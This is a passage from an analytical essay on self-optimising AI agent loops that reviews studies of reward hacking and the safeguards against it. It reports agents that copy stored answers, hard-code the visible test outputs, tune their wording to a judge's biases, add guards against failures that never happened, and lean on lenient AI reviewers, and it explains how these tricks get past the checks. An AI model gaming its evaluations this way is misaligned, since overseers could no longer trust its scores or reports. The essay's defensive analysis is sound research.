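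Wahi attributes the entire gain to wording. Precision in finding defects doesn't measure the quality of an explanation, so some of the explanations that now pass may already have been sound. That would mean the old score was too low, not that the agent got better. The two rates are also hard to compare because they seem to cover different numbers of cases. Wahi's compliance suites all have fewer than twenty cases, and at that size 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, whereas 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15 cases.

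The closest precedents Wahi cites are two 2024 studies, each with a first author named Pan. One showed that feedback loops can lead language models to game an objective while in use, without further training. The other showed that a model that repeatedly revises its own work can spontaneously start to game its evaluator.

In another loop, the optimiser was tuning the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The fitness signal was the average distance between the judge's scores and human scores. One candidate prompt had a placeholder where the rubric should have been, so the judge returned prose instead of scores, and the program that read its answers silently entered a 3 for every missing score. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's many 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the prompt without a rubric.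 Only a human audit caught that the selected judge gave all code the same rating.

The most damaging case began with faulty labels. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a certain piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. One agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses but was labelled compliant this way. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

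In the favoured-vocabulary case, the optimiser found a flaw in the judge that nobody had pointed out. If the builder corrects that flaw, a new search may well find another. In the tax-rules case, the optimiser followed a bad label, as a conscientious engineer with the same data might have done. A more honest optimiser would not have helped, but correcting the labels and running the loop again would remove the cause.

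A loop can exploit a flaw by accident, because it keeps whatever scores highest. The missing rubric could be exploited without a bad label and without the optimiser discovering the flaw. The placeholder reads like an abbreviation, and Wahi reports no sign that the optimiser knew about the default score.

Wahi argues that optimisation exploits an evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. For scattered wrong labels, whether this happens depends on how many correctly labelled cases test the same rule. Deleting the tax rules should have caused failures on every correctly labelled case that needed them, so the edit probably survived because the suite contained few such cases. For the market-research agent, a client might reject an accurate report because it arrived late, and the company might record only the rejection. If no other brief covered medical devices, the optimiser could easily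 remove good advice about them.

Wahi also found that agents with access to stored answers scored 100% on a suite where they scored 68.1% without it.

### SpecBench

Gaming is hard to count in a contract or a market report, because experts may disagree about the right answer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses programming instead. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test does both in one query.

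The hidden tests belong to the same task that the agent is working on, so they differ from the held-out tasks used elsewhere to measure whether a harness carries over to new work. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests in most settings, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent, Claude Code, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden test scores under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but no model had a gap of zero. Longer programs had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points with each tenfold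 increase in length, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Selecting by a metric can make the output worse. In one run, an agent was asked to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into a form that a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a program that simply stored the correct outputs for the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

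Such obvious exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't think this was deliberate, but they count the whole 65-point gap as reward hacking.

This is too broad, because combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an agent that wasn't gaming the tests could also have a gap. In an example from the paper's own appendix, Claude's C Compiler, which a model wrote under human supervision, had a gap of 14.5 points even though it had never been optimised on SpecBench's tests. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs, so its developers had no score that would have revealed the omission. The gap reliably shows how much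 the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from gaming.

Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Missing tests explain some failures, but others seem to come from the difficulty of the work.

### Does more optimisation always mean more gaming?

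The SpecBench paper also reprints, as an appendix, an earlier study by the same four researchers at Weco AI. That study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, reports that gaming rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

In that study, agents tried to speed up 43 graphics-chip kernels. The public score was a kernel's speed when run alone, and the private score was the speed of a full training program that used it. A case counted as gaming if the kernel was faster alone but the training program was no faster, or failed to run.

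The abstract describes 26.4% and 57.8% as rates of reward hacking, but the results section describes them as the difference between the shares of tasks with a public success and with a private success. The two descriptions match only if every kernel that speeds up training is also faster alone. The study reports gaming in 73.8% of its kernel optimisations overall, which is hard to reconcile with 57.8% at the final step.

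Even if the rise is real, it doesn't show that later improvements are more likely to be false. A task can count as gamed only once the agent has found a public speed-up, and more steps give it more chances to find one. If, for example, 36% of tasks had a public speed-up at step 10 and 78% at step 100, about 74% of the speed-ups would have failed in training at both points. The loop would have produced more false gains because it produced more gains overall. Some of the failures may also be noise, since the study required no minimum speed-up and a faster kernel may have little effect on a large training program.

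In SpecBench, the typical gap grew with longer search under two of the three search methods and stayed fairly flat under the third. The largest gaps persisted throughout and often grew. In AIDE², the gaming rate fell as the agent evolved. Gao and colleagues found that true quality improves for a while before it declines, and that a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. These results don't support the claim that more optimisation always leads to more gaming.

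Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, nevertheless argue that some gaming is unavoidable. They assume that quality has $N$ dimensions, that the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that it has a limited amount of effort to divide among them. If dimension $i$ really matters by $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it by $r_i$, the agent acts as if its weight were

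$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Dimensions outside the evaluation always lose weight relative to those inside it, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

Suppose clarity and accuracy matter equally in a market report, but the judge measures only clarity. Let $w$ and $r$ be 1, let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let quality on each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it. The effective weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. With square roots, the agent maximises the weighted sum of quality by splitting its effort in proportion to the squared weights, so it spends 80% on clarity and 20% on accuracy. Total quality is 1.34, compared with 1.41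 for an even split.

In this model, more optimisation can mean giving the agent more effort to spend, which improves both accuracy and clarity, although the split of effort stays lopsided. It can also mean making the agent follow the score more closely, which reduces accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.9 leaves only 1% of the effort for accuracy, and total quality drops to 1.09. The model predicts lower quality than the ideal split would give, but not necessarily lower than the agent started with.

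Wang and Huang say that their result holds for any evaluation with fewer dimensions than quality itself, but their proof also assumes that the evaluation ignores some dimensions completely. A single score equal to the true weighted sum of all the qualities has only one dimension, yet an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. No builder has such a score for market reports, but the example shows that the distortion comes from what the score leaves out or weights wrongly, not simply from having fewer numbers than qualities. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion is smaller when qualities improve together, as when better research makes a report both more accurate and clearer.

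Wang and Huang extend the argument to agents with many tools. Ten tools can form 45 pairs, and each pair can fail in a way that neither tool does alone, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly, coverage tends towards zero. The argument doesn't establish how much quality is lost, since many of those pairs may hardly matter. Wang and Huang propose testing whether more tools lead to worse results on unmeasured qualities, but they report no experiment. They also conjecture that very capable agents might start to undermine the evaluation itself.

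Other theoretical results depend on which changes the optimiser can make. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over a sufficiently rich, continuous range of behaviours, no useful proxy is unhackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward. For a finite set of behaviours, a useful, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable always exists under mild conditions, a result that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form. A loop that tests sixty harnesses has a finite set, but the builder would need to know how good all sixty are to find an unhackable score for them, and the next edit might make that score hackable.

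El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation of a metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are, with long tails making harm more likely. The circle-packing evaluator made an error of this kind when it gave an impossible answer a score of 35.46, while the best valid answer scored 2.636.

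If the errors have a strict limit, so does the damage. Suppose the judge's score never differs from true quality by more than $\delta$. If the final agent scores at least as high as the original, then

$$q_{\text{final}} \ge q_{\text{original}} - 2\delta$$

however many rounds the loop runs. With $\delta = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the loop can't make the agent more than 0.10 worse. Real judges rarely offer such a useful limit. Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that an expert gave 1, and with errors of three points the guarantee allows a loss of six, more than the whole scale.

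## Which safeguards catch a gamed metric?

Few judges have a tight limit on their errors, so the builder of a loop has to make those errors hard to exploit. Safeguards include restricting access to the scoring program and planting test cases that a system can pass only by cheating. Most protect the score from interference, but very few help when the score itself rewards the wrong thing.

### A fixed evaluator

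The scoring program, the reference answers and the stored results should be inaccessible to both the agent and the optimiser. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit the public records of five self-improving systems. In all five, the model reported edits that made results look better, or broke other integrity rules, without improving the agent.

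An agent that can't change the evaluator can still game the metric if it can read the answers. In some of Wahi's early runs, old result files were in the agents' working folders, and agents that used them scored 100% on all six suites he checked. Without the files and the tools to open them, scores on the same suites ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

Isolating an agent can require changing its prompt as well as removing its tools. When Wahi removed the tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still required the agent to read a reference file first. The optimiser added an instruction further down to skip the file if no tools were available, which fixed two cases. All four worked once the new instruction came before the original one and explicitly overrode it.

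A more serious drawback is that errors in a locked evaluator go uncorrected. If HASE had locked its first circle-packing evaluator, that evaluator would have kept rewarding impossible packings. Locking the evaluator also doesn't stop an optimiser from learning the judge's biases.

### Private selection scores and frozen held-out tasks

An optimiser needs detailed feedback to find improvements, but the loop can choose candidates using different results. With a private selection score, the optimiser gets feedback from one set of tasks, and the loop accepts or rejects its edits based on another set that the optimiser has no access to. *EPOCH* (Liu, Li and Srikanth, 2026) builds this into a general procedure for automatic optimisation. Where a task has separate evaluation data, the component that looks for improvements uses only training data, and a reviewer uses the evaluation data to decide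 whether to accept them.

The optimiser for the market-research agent might read reports and traces from twenty briefs, then keep or reject edits based on their scores on thirty other briefs. Adding the instruction "recommend Vietnam for kitchen appliances" could raise the score on the first set but would probably do little for the second. AIDE² also chose its rewrites by a private score.

Private scores don't correct a biased judge, and they wear out with reuse, like any other validation tasks.

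Frozen held-out tasks remain a valid test as long as no decision depends on them. Wahi's program splits a suite once, before the first edit, and keeps the same mix of passed and failed cases in both parts. After each round it reads only the overall held-out pass rate, never the individual failures, and the acceptance rule does not use that rate. But if a person stops the run because of a bad held-out result, the held-out tasks have influenced a decision. The main drawback of both safeguards is that they leave the optimiser fewer tasks to learn from.

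When the task is to improve a program, EPOCH often doesn't use a separate test set and gives the optimiser access to the whole test suite. SpecBench found large gaps between results on visible and hidden tests under these conditions.

### Separate roles for proposing and accepting

A single model that diagnoses a failure, writes the edit and approves it has every opportunity to approve its own mistakes. Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four components:

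- The critic reads the failed cases and explains them, but may not suggest any wording.
- The optimiser drafts an edit from the critic's explanation, but can't run tests or apply the edit.
- The teacher reads the edit and approves or rejects it, but can't write one.
- The orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved edits. It is the only component with tools.

Wahi separates the critic from the optimiser because a model that does both jobs may write a critique to justify an edit it was already going to make. The critic, optimiser and teacher start each round with no memory of earlier ones, so everything carried over between rounds is in the prompt and a scorecard, both of which a person can read.

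EPOCH divides the work similarly among an investigator, an executor, a reviewer and an orchestrator. The reviewer can be a language model or a threshold on the score. Liu and colleagues tried EPOCH on program code, training settings, prompts and sets of rules, and they don't claim it is the best optimiser for any of them. Experiments like theirs can show that one division of roles suits many kinds of work. Someone would have to run the same loop without the division to measure how much gaming it prevents.

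The teacher's main job in PROCTOR is to catch edits that memorise the training cases. It looks for passages of about ten words or more copied from a case and for names that occur in only one case. It also has to decide where a rule came from. For example, an edit might tell the agent to reject contracts longer than twelve months. That rule should work on new contracts if a published standard sets the limit, but it may not if the optimiser derived it from three failed contracts that ran for more than twelve months. The wording can be the same either way, so a program that checks only the text can't tell the two rules apart.

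The teacher is a language model reviewing text that another model wrote to get approved. It approved six edits that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. After a rejection, the optimiser gets up to three attempts in the same conversation, so the teacher's objections remain in its context. Wahi admits that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be more likely to satisfy this teacher. A review uses roughly 10,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what a full test run uses.

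### Mechanical checks that overrule the model

Before the teacher sees an edit, PROCTOR runs four checks that don't use a language model. The edit may add at most one example. It may change at most two instructions, or five if the critic has asked for a larger restructuring. It may not instruct the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services. The edited prompt must still load correctly and specify the same output format. PROCTOR rejects an edit that fails any check, even if the teacher would have approved it.

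Wahi's acceptance rule combines these checks with the teacher's verdict and a new test run. Write $S$ for the current prompt, $p$ for the edit and $S \oplus p$ for the edited prompt. $M(p)$ is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, and $T(p)$ is 1 if the teacher approves it. The loop applies the edit only if

$$M(p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad T(p) = 1$$

It then measures the pass rate $R$ on the training cases again and keeps the edit only if

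$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

The rule doesn't fully protect against metric gaming. In Wahi's contract suites, a judge decides whether some or all of the answers pass, so the pass rate $R$ depends partly on its judgement. The edit that made the agent fill its explanations with terms the judge favours changes an instruction, breaks no format and raises $R$, so only the teacher could have stopped it. The mechanical checks can overrule the teacher, but they can't correct the judge's decisions.

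Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 iterations on ten suites:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible test case | 1 |

Wahi describes each of the 13 as a corrupted or worse version that the system did not promote. This is too generous, because there were no matching runs without the safeguards, so the count can't show how much damage they prevented or how many good edits they blocked. He leaves the comparison with another optimiser to a companion paper.

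The six pass rates also fell, whereas gaming would have raised them. Any loop that keeps the higher-scoring version would have rejected those edits without a teacher or a list of checks. Some of the edits may have been harmless, with the drop due to chance.

The two edits with too many examples seem to have broken a limit that the optimiser hadn't been given. Its instructions allowed three examples, while the check allowed one. A human audit caught the placeholder, so it is odd that the placeholder is listed among the automatic rejections.

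The best evidence for the extra checks is therefore the three edits about files and commands and the one impossible test case. None of the safeguards was triggered on the largest suite, which had 100 cases. The checks are still worth having because they add almost no overhead. But they catch only what someone thought to list, so an edit that uses unusual wording to send the agent to a file could get through.

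### Test cases that no honest system can pass

One of Wahi's 47 contract cases mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening passage as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so when some runs passed all 47 cases, Wahi discovered that the agents were copying stored answers.

He now recommends planting such a case in every suite. He calls it a canary, after the fake credentials that security teams plant to detect intruders. An honest agent can pass at most 46 of the 47 cases, so a perfect score triggers an audit. For the market-research agent, the builder could store a reference answer that recommends a country that doesn't exist. If the agent recommends it too, it has almost certainly seen the answer.

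A canary requires one extra test case and works however the agent got the answers. It can't detect an agent that tailors its output to the judge, because doing so doesn't require the stored answer. An agent could also fail the canary deliberately, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

The builder should check the canary itself rather than wait for a perfect score, since an agent with stored answers might still fail some other case. The canary should also stay out of the optimiser's feedback. Otherwise, the optimiser may add a rule about full stops to fix the failed case.

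### Shortcuts shared by a whole benchmark

Held-out tasks normally come from the same benchmark as the search tasks, with the same file layout, tools and output format. A shortcut that depends on any of these works equally well on both sets.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, whose questions are about US Treasury documents. In its 697 documents, 95.2% of the identified unit statements, such as "in millions of dollars", come directly before a table. An optimiser could tell the agent to look for the unit only in the line before the table. This would help on held-out questions too, but it could fail on documents that put the unit in a footnote.

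Suppose an optimiser makes a real improvement worth 4 points and adds a shortcut worth 6. The score rises by 10 points on both the search tasks and the held-out tasks. A test for overfitting compares the two gains and finds no difference.

To expose such shortcuts, Zhu, Huang and colleagues built CHASE, which adds a second agent called the challenger. The challenger changes how the benchmark presents its tasks but leaves the questions, answers, documents and scoring alone. The evolved harness then has to keep its gain over the initial one. If $R(H)$ is the score of harness $H$ on the original benchmark, $R_b(H)$ its score under changed presentation $b$, and $H_0$ the initial harness, the two gains are

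$$G(H) = R(H) - R(H_0) \qquad\qquad G_b(H) = R_b(H) - R_b(H_0)$$

and the lost gain is

$$\Delta_b(H) = G(H) - G_b(H)$$

In the example, the initial harness might score 50 on the original benchmark and 48 under the new presentation, while the evolved harness scores 60 and 52. The gain falls from 10 points to 4, so the lost gain is 6. Comparing only the evolved harness's scores would overstate the loss as 8 points, because the new presentation also lowered the initial harness's score by 2.

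Each round of CHASE has four steps:

1. The optimiser proposes new harnesses. The loop keeps the highest-scoring one that loses no more than 5 points of gain under any presentation on its list, or goes back to the initial harness if nothing better qualifies.
2. The challenger proposes new presentations. A program rejects any that alter the tasks, the available information, the tools or the scoring.
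3. The loop tests up to two of the remaining presentations and picks the one with the larger lost gain.
4. It measures the lost gain again on tasks reserved for confirmation. If the loss is still large enough, the presentation joins the list for later rounds.

The fourth step is necessary because the challenger's search is also subject to the winner's curse. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the presentations chosen in three rounds showed lost gains of 4.4, 12.2 and 6.7 points. On other questions, the lost gains were −1.6, 9.8 and 0.0 points, so only the second presentation joined the list.

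**The SWE-Bench Pro result.** On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent has to fix problems in real software projects. The challenger put tags around the description of each problem and reversed the order of the fields in the output of commands. Zhu, Huang and colleagues compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, an existing optimiser, on 21 tasks that neither had used, with five attempts per task:

| Harness | Original score | Score under new presentation | Original gain | Gain under new presentation |
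|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 56.19 | 57.14 | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76 | 60.95 | 8.57 | 3.81 |
| CHASE | 67.62 | 67.62 | 11.43 | 10.48 |

When the presentation changed, HarnessEvolve's lead over the initial harness shrank from 9 successes to 4 out of 105 attempts, a loss of more than half. CHASE's lead shrank from 12 to 11, a loss of less than a tenth. These numbers are small, and the confidence intervals for the differences between the two methods' scores include zero. CHASE had also used the same change of presentation during its search, and HarnessEvolve hadn't. The result therefore suggests that CHASE can protect a gain against a change it has prepared for, which is easier than protecting it against a new one.

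The artificial benchmark Syn-Ledger gives clearer results because the researchers planted its shortcuts themselves. For example, the documents that contained the answer tended to have shorter file names. On 208 final tasks, HarnessEvolve scored 93.6% with the shortcuts and 18.3% without them. CHASE scored 87.2% and 38.3%, and the initial harness 81.9% and 15.2%. CHASE did about twice as well as HarnessEvolve without the shortcuts, but someone who saw only the ordinary scores would have chosen HarnessEvolve. The test favours CHASE, since all the shortcuts were in the presentation, which CHASE's challenger changes.

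A harness that fails under a new format may be fragile rather than gaming the metric. In the first round on OfficeQA, the evolved harness led the initial one by 8.2 points, but it trailed by 5.1 after the challenger moved the text of each search result into a renamed field. Zhu, Huang and colleagues suspected that the harness relied on the usual position of units and notes. But its score stayed the same when they also moved these in front of the tables, so the renamed field seems a likelier cause. If the search tool's supplier guarantees its format, relying on that format is reasonable, and the builder can exclude it from the challenger's changes.

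**The limit on lost gain can reject the better harness.** In the second OfficeQA round, one candidate gained 15.3 points on the original benchmark and 9.2 under the new presentation. The difference, a lost gain of 6.1 points, was over the limit of 5, so the loop discarded the candidate and returned to the initial harness. The candidate that won the next round gained only 4.1 points on the original and nothing under the new presentation. The rejected candidate did better on both, although these figures come from 49 questions and are noisy. Choosing the harness with the largest gain under its worst presentation would have kept the rejected candidate.

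CHASE's final OfficeQA harness scored 68.9% on 76 new questions, compared with 68.0% for the initial harness, a difference well within chance. The search used 689 million tokens, compared with 283 million for HarnessCompass, a similar optimiser that uses a fixed filter on edits instead of a challenger. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also prove limits on how much of a gain can depend on shortcuts, but these limits are very loose for benchmarks of this size. With 76 questions and two presentations, the allowance for sampling error alone is 68 points at 95% confidence.

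For the market-research agent, a challenger could shuffle the search results or rename the fields that contain them. An agent that had learned to rely on whatever came first would lose its gain, but one that had learned to list seven markets would keep it, because CHASE does not change the scoring and the judge would still rate the longer list higher.

### Repairs for failures that never happened

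Some bad edits don't raise the score. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the logs of a simple board game and a menu of four possible additions to the harness. One was a guard that would block moves that broke a "special rule". In the main experiment, every move in the logs was legal and labelled as legal, so the right answer was to add nothing.

Five models completed 60 runs in total on each kind of log. They recognised real violations, adding the guard in all 60 runs where the log contained one, and never added it when the moves had no pattern. When some games happened to use the same square repeatedly, the models added the guard in 15 of 60 runs and explained that it would stop violations, although a program confirmed that none had occurred. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of those 15 runs, so the overall rate is weak evidence about optimisers in general.

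The models probably associated repeated moves with real board games, some of which have rules about repetition. Three patterns that don't match any familiar rule never triggered the guard in 180 runs. Removing the assumption that the games had failed from the instructions also stopped the false repairs, as did adding one sentence stating that the list of rules was complete. A builder can make both changes to an optimiser's prompt with very little effort.

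Wahi's acceptance rule wouldn't catch such an edit, because a guard that does nothing can't lower the pass rate. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. After four rounds, 11 of 60 runs had the useless guard, even though the instructions no longer assumed any failures. When the logs contained some real failures and the rule required the score to rise, the guard got into 2 of 60 runs, both times in the same batch as useful edits.

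A third rule accepted a guard only if the optimiser cited a failure that a program could confirm and that the guard prevented. This rule kept the useless guard out of all 60 runs and accepted the useful edits every time.

The guard did no harm in the game, but a similar edit could harm a market-research agent. An optimiser might treat repeated citation of one source, which is common in reports, as a fault and forbid it. The third rule would require an example of a report that had failed for this reason. But the rule depends on a reliable way to confirm failures, and for most faults in a market report the only available check is the judge, which can also flag faults that aren't there.

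### Failures without a mechanical remedy

One of Wahi's contracts had an illegal initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal. It also had a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. A human expert disagreed with the judge.

None of the safeguards above would correct this verdict. The evaluator was intact, the agent hadn't seen the answer, and presenting the contract differently would not change the judge's priorities. A builder can write an order of severity into the rubric, but Wahi had little success improving a judge with better rubric text. He lists the wrong ranking of harms as an open problem, along with judges that reject a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference.

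To partly correct for lenient judges, he suggests capping the score automatically once the system has verified a serious fault. He would split the judging among four roles: one collects the facts, one argues for the work, one argues against it, and one decides. He hasn't tested this design.

The table matches the failures to the safeguards. "None" means that no mechanical check discussed here would reliably catch the failure.

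| Failure | Safeguard | Mechanical remedy | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimiser changes the scoring program or the stored results | Fixed evaluator out of its reach | Yes | Mistakes already in the evaluator |
| The agent reads stored answers | Isolated workspace, impossible test case | Yes | An agent that fails the impossible case on purpose |
| An edit memorises the search tasks | Private selection scores, frozen held-out tasks | Yes, with enough tasks | Shortcuts that also work on the hidden tasks |
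| A broken prompt earns a default score | Check that the prompt loads and keeps its output format | Yes | Damage that leaves the format intact |
| An edit lowers the pass rate | New test run, then return to the old version | Yes | Small losses hidden by chance |
| A shortcut works on the whole benchmark | CHASE | Partial | Presentations the challenger doesn't try, and faults in the scoring |
| An edit repairs a failure that never happened | Proof of a real failure before acceptance | Only where a program can confirm the failure | Imagined faults in prose |
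| The judge is too lenient | Maximum scores for verified faults | Partial and untested | Faults that nobody verifies |
| The optimiser learns the judge's favourite words or length | Separate reviewer | None | Edits that the reviewer also likes |
| A reference label is wrong | None | None | The whole failure |
| The judge ranks harms wrongly | Order of severity in the rubric | None | Verdicts that ignore the rubric |
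| The judge rejects correct reasons in different words | None | None | The whole failure |

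## How much human checking is still needed?

An optimisation loop can run without people, but people may still be needed to show that its result is better. The builder can prove from a log that nobody intervened, but showing an improvement requires a measure of what the user wants, and a judge's score may not be one. Wahi's optimiser selected, without human help, a judge that gave every program a 3, and only a human audit revealed the mistake.

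### When an automatic measure is enough

An automatic final measure is enough when it checks exactly what the user wants. If a mathematician wants a proof, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step, regardless of how the search found it. If a company wants a faster program, it can time the program on its own machines and confirm that the results haven't changed.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, or that the timing reflects real use. For example, many of the kernels in the study by Srikanth and colleagues were faster when run alone but not in training. A person can make this check once for the whole search instead of reading every output.

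Test suites are less conclusive because they can pass code that nobody would want to maintain and fail code that is good. OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

No automatic check for a market report is nearly as reliable as a proof checker is for a proof. The client wants to choose a good market, and it may take years to find out whether she did. Even then, her sales will depend on much besides the report.

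### When tests pass and experts refuse

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared automatic tests with expert review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' own tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches and found that none was ready to merge without changes.

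Eleven of those 15 patches had also failed the tests, so only the other four show experts disagreeing with the tests. None of the four was accepted, but with so few patches, that is compatible with a true acceptance rate of about a half. The tests had missed several problems in these patches: all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. METR's staff estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole job.

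The follow-up, METR (2026), is much stronger. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches from agents running on five models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told which patches came from agents.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as full marks. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

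The adjustment depends on just 47 patches, so the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, and METR's margins of error do not include that uncertainty. The agents also could not respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human developer would. METR therefore presents the result as a warning about benchmark scores, not as a limit on what agents can do. All five models are now at least a year old.

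A self-optimising loop depends on its score rising when the work improves, and here the tests tracked quality only roughly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only from 60 to 63, although the quality of the code improved. A loop that used these tests as its score would have overrated the change to Opus 4 and missed most of the change to Sonnet 4.5.

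The tests were more reliable when they rejected a patch. The maintainers reviewed patches for 27 issues on which an agent had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one. METR didn't choose these patches at random, but the result suggests that tests could be used to filter out failures, so that experts need to read only the patches that pass.

### Research papers that only their agents finished

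Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that no test can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

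The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and writing so dense that it hid what the agents had done. The researchers had already given the agents an extra day and asked them to make the papers more readable.

The AI reviewers were milder. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but mostly returned a "weak reject". One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The AI reviewers mentioned many of the faults the authors considered most serious, but listed them among minor complaints, so the agents added caveats when they should have started again.

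Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one. The human graders may also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Two papers are a small sample, although a further run with a different model and harness had similar faults.

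The researchers also tried to improve the harness automatically. After the pilot runs, they gave the logs to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and asked it to prevent the same failures. It made broad changes based on single examples and, in the researchers' view, didn't address the main problems. They made only one attempt and didn't run a scored search, but the result suggests that an optimiser may have the same poor judgement as the agent it is meant to repair.

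### When the judge and the customers agreed

Automatic scores can also predict what people want. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at their employer, the bank Nubank, that answers customers who ask where their new card is. Automatic judges checked its conversations for faults such as failing to resolve the problem, and the bank then tried eleven versions on real customers. Versions with fewer faults had more satisfied customers. The two best versions cut the judged failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by 37 points, on a scale based on whether customers would recommend the service. Another version did only slightly better on the judges' criteria, and satisfaction rose very little.

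Three analysts labelled each of the 90 to 888 examples per criterion, and an optimiser tuned the judges' prompts to match the labels. On new examples, the four judges with published results agreed with the analysts 73% to 89% of the time. Judges that make many errors can therefore still be useful for choosing between versions.

However, the size of the judged improvement was a poor guide to the real one. In the bank's debt-management agent, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40 points. In its credit-limit agent, judged failures on two criteria fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points.

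People also wrote the new versions of these agents, so no optimiser was searching for changes that the judges overrated. The agreement between judges and customers might not hold under a long automatic search. Some later versions could order a replacement card themselves, an improvement large enough for both judges and customers to notice. The figures come from the bank's own staff, who had used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions before customers saw them.

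### A blinded comparison of old and new reports

The most direct way to check a self-optimised agent is to have people compare its reports with those of the original agent. The builder takes 100 briefs the loop never used and runs both versions on each. Someone outside the project removes anything that identifies the version, puts the reports in the same layout and shuffles their order. An analyst then picks the report she would rather give to the client.

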